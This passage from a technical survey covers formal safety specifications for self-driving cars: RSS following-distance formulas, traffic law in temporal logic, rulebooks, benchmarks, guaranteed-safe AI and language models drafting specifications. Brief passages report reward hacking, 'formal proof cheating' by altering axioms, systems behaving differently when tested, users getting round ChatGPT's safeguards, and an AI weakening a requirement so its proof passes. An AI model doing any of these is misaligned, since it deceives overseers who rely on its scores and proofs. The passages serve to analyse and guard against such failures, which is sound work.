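Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, reject the most obvious requirement, that the car never has an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has other cars on every side, and it can do nothing if they swerve into it. The three researchers, from Mobileye, therefore ask for a car that never causes an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others. It starts from five common-sense rules:

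- do not hit anyone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- do not insist on right of way when others fail to give it;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a formula. In the worst case, the car in front brakes at its maximum rate, b_max. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at a rate a throughout that time, and then brakes at b_min or harder. With v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

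$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car covers 6.1 metres before it brakes and 53.0 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres before it stops. The rear car must therefore stay at least 34.1 metres behind. The braking rule for a stationary obstacle, in the section on runtime guards, is the same formula without the last term.

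Hasuo points out that RSS fits the Simplex architecture, with the formula as the switching rule and braking as the fallback. The five rules also work like a contract between drivers, since each driver must follow them and may assume that the others do too. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof that the distance rule prevents collisions in a model of two cars. It also presents a way to turn the model into Python code that the proof still covers.

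### Where the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max. If it brakes at 10 m/s² in the example above, the rear car needs a gap of 39.1 metres but has only 34.1, so the cars collide. Engineers can raise b_max to cover more cases, but as it grows, the required gap approaches the one needed behind a stationary car, and traffic can no longer flow normally. Mathematics can't determine how much risk to accept in exchange for usable roads, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as b_max.

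*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a case in which the gap required by the formula does not prevent a collision. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but they can collide before then. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and both start braking at once. The formula requires a gap of 6.25 metres, because the rear car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the front car needs 50. But the rear car gains 12.5 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so with a gap of 6.25 metres it hits the front car after about 0.7 seconds. The original proof had excluded this case by assuming that the front car has the better brakes. Koopman and colleagues added a second condition to cover it.

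They also calculated how much the safe distance depends on grip. For two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second, the safe distance is 727 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car is on a very good surface. It is about 40 metres if both have ordinary brakes on a good road, and 1.4 metres if the rear car brakes extremely well and the front car poorly. A car that always kept 727 metres would be safe but impractical in summer conditions.

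Their solution is to divide the operating conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and to prove a separate distance for each. The car switches between these distances as conditions change. Each proof is exact within its region, and the uncertainty is whether the car has identified the region correctly. That can be hard, since the front car's tyres may run on cleared road while the rear car's, slightly to one side, run on ice.

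The formula also takes the positions and speeds as given, so every perception error discussed earlier can affect its result. It covers only one kind of situation. Hasuo notes that each kind, such as a junction or a car cutting in, needs its own rule and proof, and that there are a huge number of such situations.

### Traffic law in temporal logic

Traffic law covers many more situations than RSS, but it is written for people. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates the German rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G) and "until" to ordinary logic. Each rule has a premise, which states when the rule applies, including any exceptions, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do.

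German law forbids overtaking on the right. Drivers may nevertheless do it in dense traffic, in a lane that branches off, and in an acceleration lane. They may also do it on multi-lane roads in built-up areas, though not on a motorway that runs through one. In simplified notation, the rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\neg\text{branching}\wedge\neg\text{accelerating}\wedge\neg\text{dense}\wedge(\neg\text{built-up}\vee\text{motorway})\Rightarrow\neg\text{pass right}\big)$$

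If one bracket were misplaced, so that "motorway" was an alternative to the whole premise and not just to "¬built-up", the formula would forbid passing on the right in a motorway traffic jam, where the law allows it. The formula would still be well-formed, and a verifier would enforce it without flagging the error.

Each word in the formula then needs a definition that a program can evaluate, and the law often lacks one. It gives no figure for dense traffic, so Esterle and colleagues chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. It does not define overtaking either. Earlier researchers had taken it to mean changing lane, passing and returning, but German courts count passing alone as overtaking. An overtaking driver must also be "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. A court had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for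 cars because they had no other figure.

They also found two rules that contradict each other. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let the others in one at a time, like the teeth of a zip. The law does not make the zip rule an exception to right of way, and after a crash courts often divide the blame. People can live with this ambiguity. But if engineers put both rules into ψ as absolute requirements, no behaviour will satisfy ψ in some situations.

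### Ranking rules that conflict

A rulebook deals with such conflicts by giving rules priorities. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced rulebooks for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines a rulebook as a pair ⟨R, ≤⟩, where R is a finite set of rules and ≤ is an ordering on them. One rule can outrank another, two rules can rank equally, or their order can be left open. Developers settle the open cases later, for example to suit a particular country.

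Suppose a parked van sticks out into the lane. A car can stay in its lane and pass too close to the van, or cross the lane marking and keep a proper distance. If clearance outranks lane keeping, the car should cross the marking. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) adds a way to compare two paths when the highest-ranked rules they break have the same rank. The better path is the one whose worst violation at that rank is smaller.

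If a strict order ranks clearance above lane-keeping, a clearance one centimetre too small is worse than even the largest departure from the lane. Weighing penalties against each other avoids this problem. With a strict order, engineers have to prevent absurd results by adding more high-ranking rules, such as one about oncoming traffic.

The right order of the rules can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) sorts rules into five groups: immediate safety, keeping to the road's structure, safer and smoother traffic flow, being predictable to others, and passenger comfort. It changes the order of the groups to suit the context, for example around emergency vehicles or at a busy junction, where hesitation can confuse other drivers. So somebody must also specify when each order applies. *ScenicRules* proposes adjusting the priorities using data, which would save work, but then part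 of the specification is itself learned and can be wrong in situations the labelled examples don't cover.

### Testing the rules on recorded drivers

One way to find mistakes in a formalised rule is to apply it to recordings of people. Esterle and colleagues did this with traffic at a merge in Germany and another in China. They reasoned that if nearly everyone breaks a rule, the formula is probably wrong, and the recordings helped them correct several definitions. The following violations remained:

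| Violation | German site | Chinese site |
|---|---|---|
| Not merging in turn where a lane ends | about 1% of vehicles | over 2% of vehicles |
| Following too closely | about 8% of the time | about 4% of the time |
| Changing lane without a safe distance to the car behind | about 1 in 4 lane changes | about 1 in 4 lane changes |

These rates depend on the formula as well as on the drivers. An earlier study of following distance found far fewer violations, and Esterle and colleagues attribute the difference to the one-second reaction time they included. The law requires a distance that lets the driver stop safely if the car in front suddenly brakes, but it does not specify a reaction time.

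Other recordings also show people treating the rules loosely. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in data from Waymo did not strictly keep to the safe distance or the speed limit. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets. Depending on the dataset, 0.8% to 6.3% of road users exceeded 14 m/s, roughly the usual urban limit, and 0.04% to 1.8% crossed a solid line. Some of these apparent violations are measurement errors. One dataset contains speeds of almost 100 m/s and cars that point in the wrong direction.

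Percentages like these also depend on the denominator. At most 0.04% of all recorded road users came closer than 1.5 metres to the side of a bicycle, the minimum overtaking distance in German towns. But in three of the four datasets, at least a quarter of the sideways distances to nearby bicycles were below 1.5 metres. The first percentage is so small because its denominator includes all road users, most of whom were never near a bicycle.

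The same problem affects scores for automated drivers. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) checks 25 rules and scores each one as

$$c_r=100\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\alpha_r(k)\,\phi_r(k)\right)$$

where T is the number of time steps, α is 1 when the rule applies, and φ is 1 when the car breaks it. A car that breaks a rule about pedestrian crossings every time it applies still scores 98 if the rule applies in only 2% of the steps. A car that breaks a permanent rule in 5% of the steps scores 95. The score works for its purpose there, which is to compare two planners on identical scenarios, but it would be a poor requirement. Some of the 25 rules flag even recorded expert driving at high rates.

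When recorded driving violates the formulas, a planner that imitates the recordings will learn the violations. But if the developer makes the planner obey every formula exactly, it will drive differently from the people around it, who may not expect that.

### Good scores for the wrong behaviour

Many driving benchmarks avoid the choice by leaving out most of the law. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that a planner can score nearly perfectly on conventional benchmarks while systematically breaking traffic rules, because the usual measures reward reaching the destination efficiently without collisions. This is the same problem as in the vacuum cleaner example. A developer who selects planners by such a score has no reason to prefer one that obeys traffic signs.

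If a benchmark measured only compliance with signs, a car could score well by never setting off or by getting stuck before it finished a turn. *TrafficSignBench* therefore multiplies compliance with the sign by whether the car reached its destination, in 29 types of scenario. A car can't score well by ignoring the sign or by failing to arrive, but this holds only for the signs included in the benchmark.

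Rehan and colleagues describe two versions of this failure in AI systems more generally. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. In formal proof cheating, a system produces a proof that passes the formal checks only because the system has altered the axioms or definitions.

### "Cause no harm" as a requirement

Every narrow requirement leaves something out, but *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives reasons to doubt that a broad one would work better. According to the survey, even a literal translation of a whole body of law would be far beyond current methods, and it would work badly in practice because lawmakers expect people to interpret laws flexibly, case by case. The survey also reports the view of some safety researchers that any explicit set of ethical rules is incomplete and will lead to perverse results outside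 its intended setting.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, are more hopeful. The 17 authors include Russell and Seshia, whose work on verification appears in earlier sections. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world;
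- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

These correspond to the environment model, the required property and the verifier from the first section, but the programme differs in scope. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, if possible using worst-case assumptions where it is uncertain. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes reliable with enough computation.

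The paper's main argument is that testing cannot provide enough confidence in very capable systems. Developers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

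The comparison is weaker than it looks, because "the bridge stays up" is an easy requirement to state. For AI, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rule that the system never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. That requires formal definitions of harm and causation. A surgeon injures patients in order to cure them, and a car that stops to protect a pedestrian may delay an ambulance. Refusing to act can also do harm. Somebody would have to decide in advance how the definitions should handle all such cases.

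Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general. They point to existing theoretical proposals and to definitions that apply only in a particular context. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications, perhaps learned. Several specifications would protect against a mistake in one, but not against an omission they all share. A learned specification would need checking like any other learned module.

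The world model may be the harder component. RSS needs only a few numbers to model two cars in one lane, and ice or a slope can still make them wrong. A model for a general-purpose assistant would have to describe how people react to what the assistant tells them. If the model allowed for every possible reaction, hardly any answer would be provably safe, just as no brakes could guarantee safety if obstacles could appear one metre ahead. Allowing only for likely reactions would make the guarantee depend on someone's estimate of what is likely.

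Parts of the programme already exist on a small scale. ScenicProver's result for the drone, for example, has a simulator as its world model, a precise requirement and a bound on the probability of success. It does not meet the definition because nobody has bounded the difference between the simulator and real flight. Such results support the programme for narrow systems whose harms people can list, but they are little evidence that anyone could specify harm for a system that can do almost anything.

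### Letting AI write the specification

AI has made proofs much easier to write, as the agent-written proofs for ScenicProver's drone showed. This makes specifications more worth writing, and more of the remaining risk is now that they state the wrong thing. The natural next step is to let AI write the specifications too.

Early work on translating rules into formal logic had little test data. *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses language models to translate traffic rules into a temporal logic with time limits, had to create its own dataset of 50 rules and formulas.

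Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, tested a language model on an earlier step, deciding when a rule applies. They split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had people label each one with the situations it covers, chosen from a tree of 227 labels such as "T-intersection". They then had the model assign the labels and measured its recall, the share of the correct labels that it found, and its precision, the share of its labels that were correct.

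| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95.6% | 19.3% |
| Model alone, reasoning before it answers | 93.9% | 23.0% |
| Model with relevant passages from an official document | 92.5% | 39.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled provisions | 39.0% | 87.3% |
| Jian and colleagues' method | 95.3% | 76.3% |

By itself, the model applied rules far too widely. If a provision merely mentioned traffic lights, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk", probably because they usually occur together. The fine-tuned model made the opposite mistake and missed most of the correct labels. The researchers' own method trains a short piece of input for each label, which the model reads along with the provision. Even so, nearly a quarter of its labels were wrong. All the tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model, so they are weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 could do.

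Jian and colleagues also had the model write the resulting requirements. They report that their method raised accuracy by 36.9% for obligations and 38.2% for prohibitions, measured by comparing the output's wording and meaning with those of human-written requirements. Word overlap can miss the errors that matter most. For example, "the vehicle must overtake" and "the vehicle must not overtake" share four words and score 0.89 out of 1 for overlap, despite the reversed meaning. Scoring obligations and prohibitions separately, as the researchers did, should expose some of these reversals.

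Rehan and colleagues' pipeline produces rules in formal logic, starting from a goal, such as merging into heavy traffic, and a list of legal and safety principles. They took the legal principles from Esterle and colleagues' formalised rules and had ChatGPT add more. GPT-4o mini, another small model, breaks the goal into conditions, merges duplicates, judges which conditions are necessary or sufficient, and translates them into logic. A separate stage is meant to check the syntax, look for contradictions and test safety properties, but the published experiment covers only writing the rules.

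The paper concludes that the translations keep the meaning intact, but its two examples suggest otherwise. The model translated "Sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely" as

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{safe front}(x)\wedge\text{safe rear}(x)\leftarrow\neg\text{dense}(x)\big)$$

The sentence states a condition that the driver must meet, but under the formula, distances are safe whenever traffic is not dense. Two cars one metre apart on an otherwise empty motorway are a counterexample. The other example translates "Driver maintains control of the vehicle" as "a car doesn't collide if it has safe distances in front and behind and does not change lanes". This formula leaves out control, and it is also false, because a car that meets these conditions can still hit a fallen tree in its own lane.

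Both formulas have correct syntax, and neither contradicts itself. If they entered the list of accepted facts, a prover could use them to "prove" that a car is safe when it isn't. The model makes similar mistakes when judging whether conditions are sufficient. For keeping a constant speed on a motorway, it accepted a set that does not exclude obstacles on the road.

People can catch such errors by looking at cases instead of formulas. A program can search for a situation that a formula permits, such as the two cars one metre apart, and a person can judge whether it should be allowed. Replaying recorded behaviour also works, as it did for the telecom rule in the previous section. Simulation can help too. *Slow Down, Move Over* links its formal model to executable code, so people can trace a failure in a simulated drive back to the faulty assumption in the model. All of these methods find errors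 only in the cases that a person or program tries.

An AI system that writes both the requirement and the proof can make its task easier by weakening the requirement, and the proof will still pass the checker. ScenicProver's agent could not do this because it did not write the theorems. If an AI system also drafts the contracts behind the theorems, people need to review and finalize them before any human or machine prover starts work.
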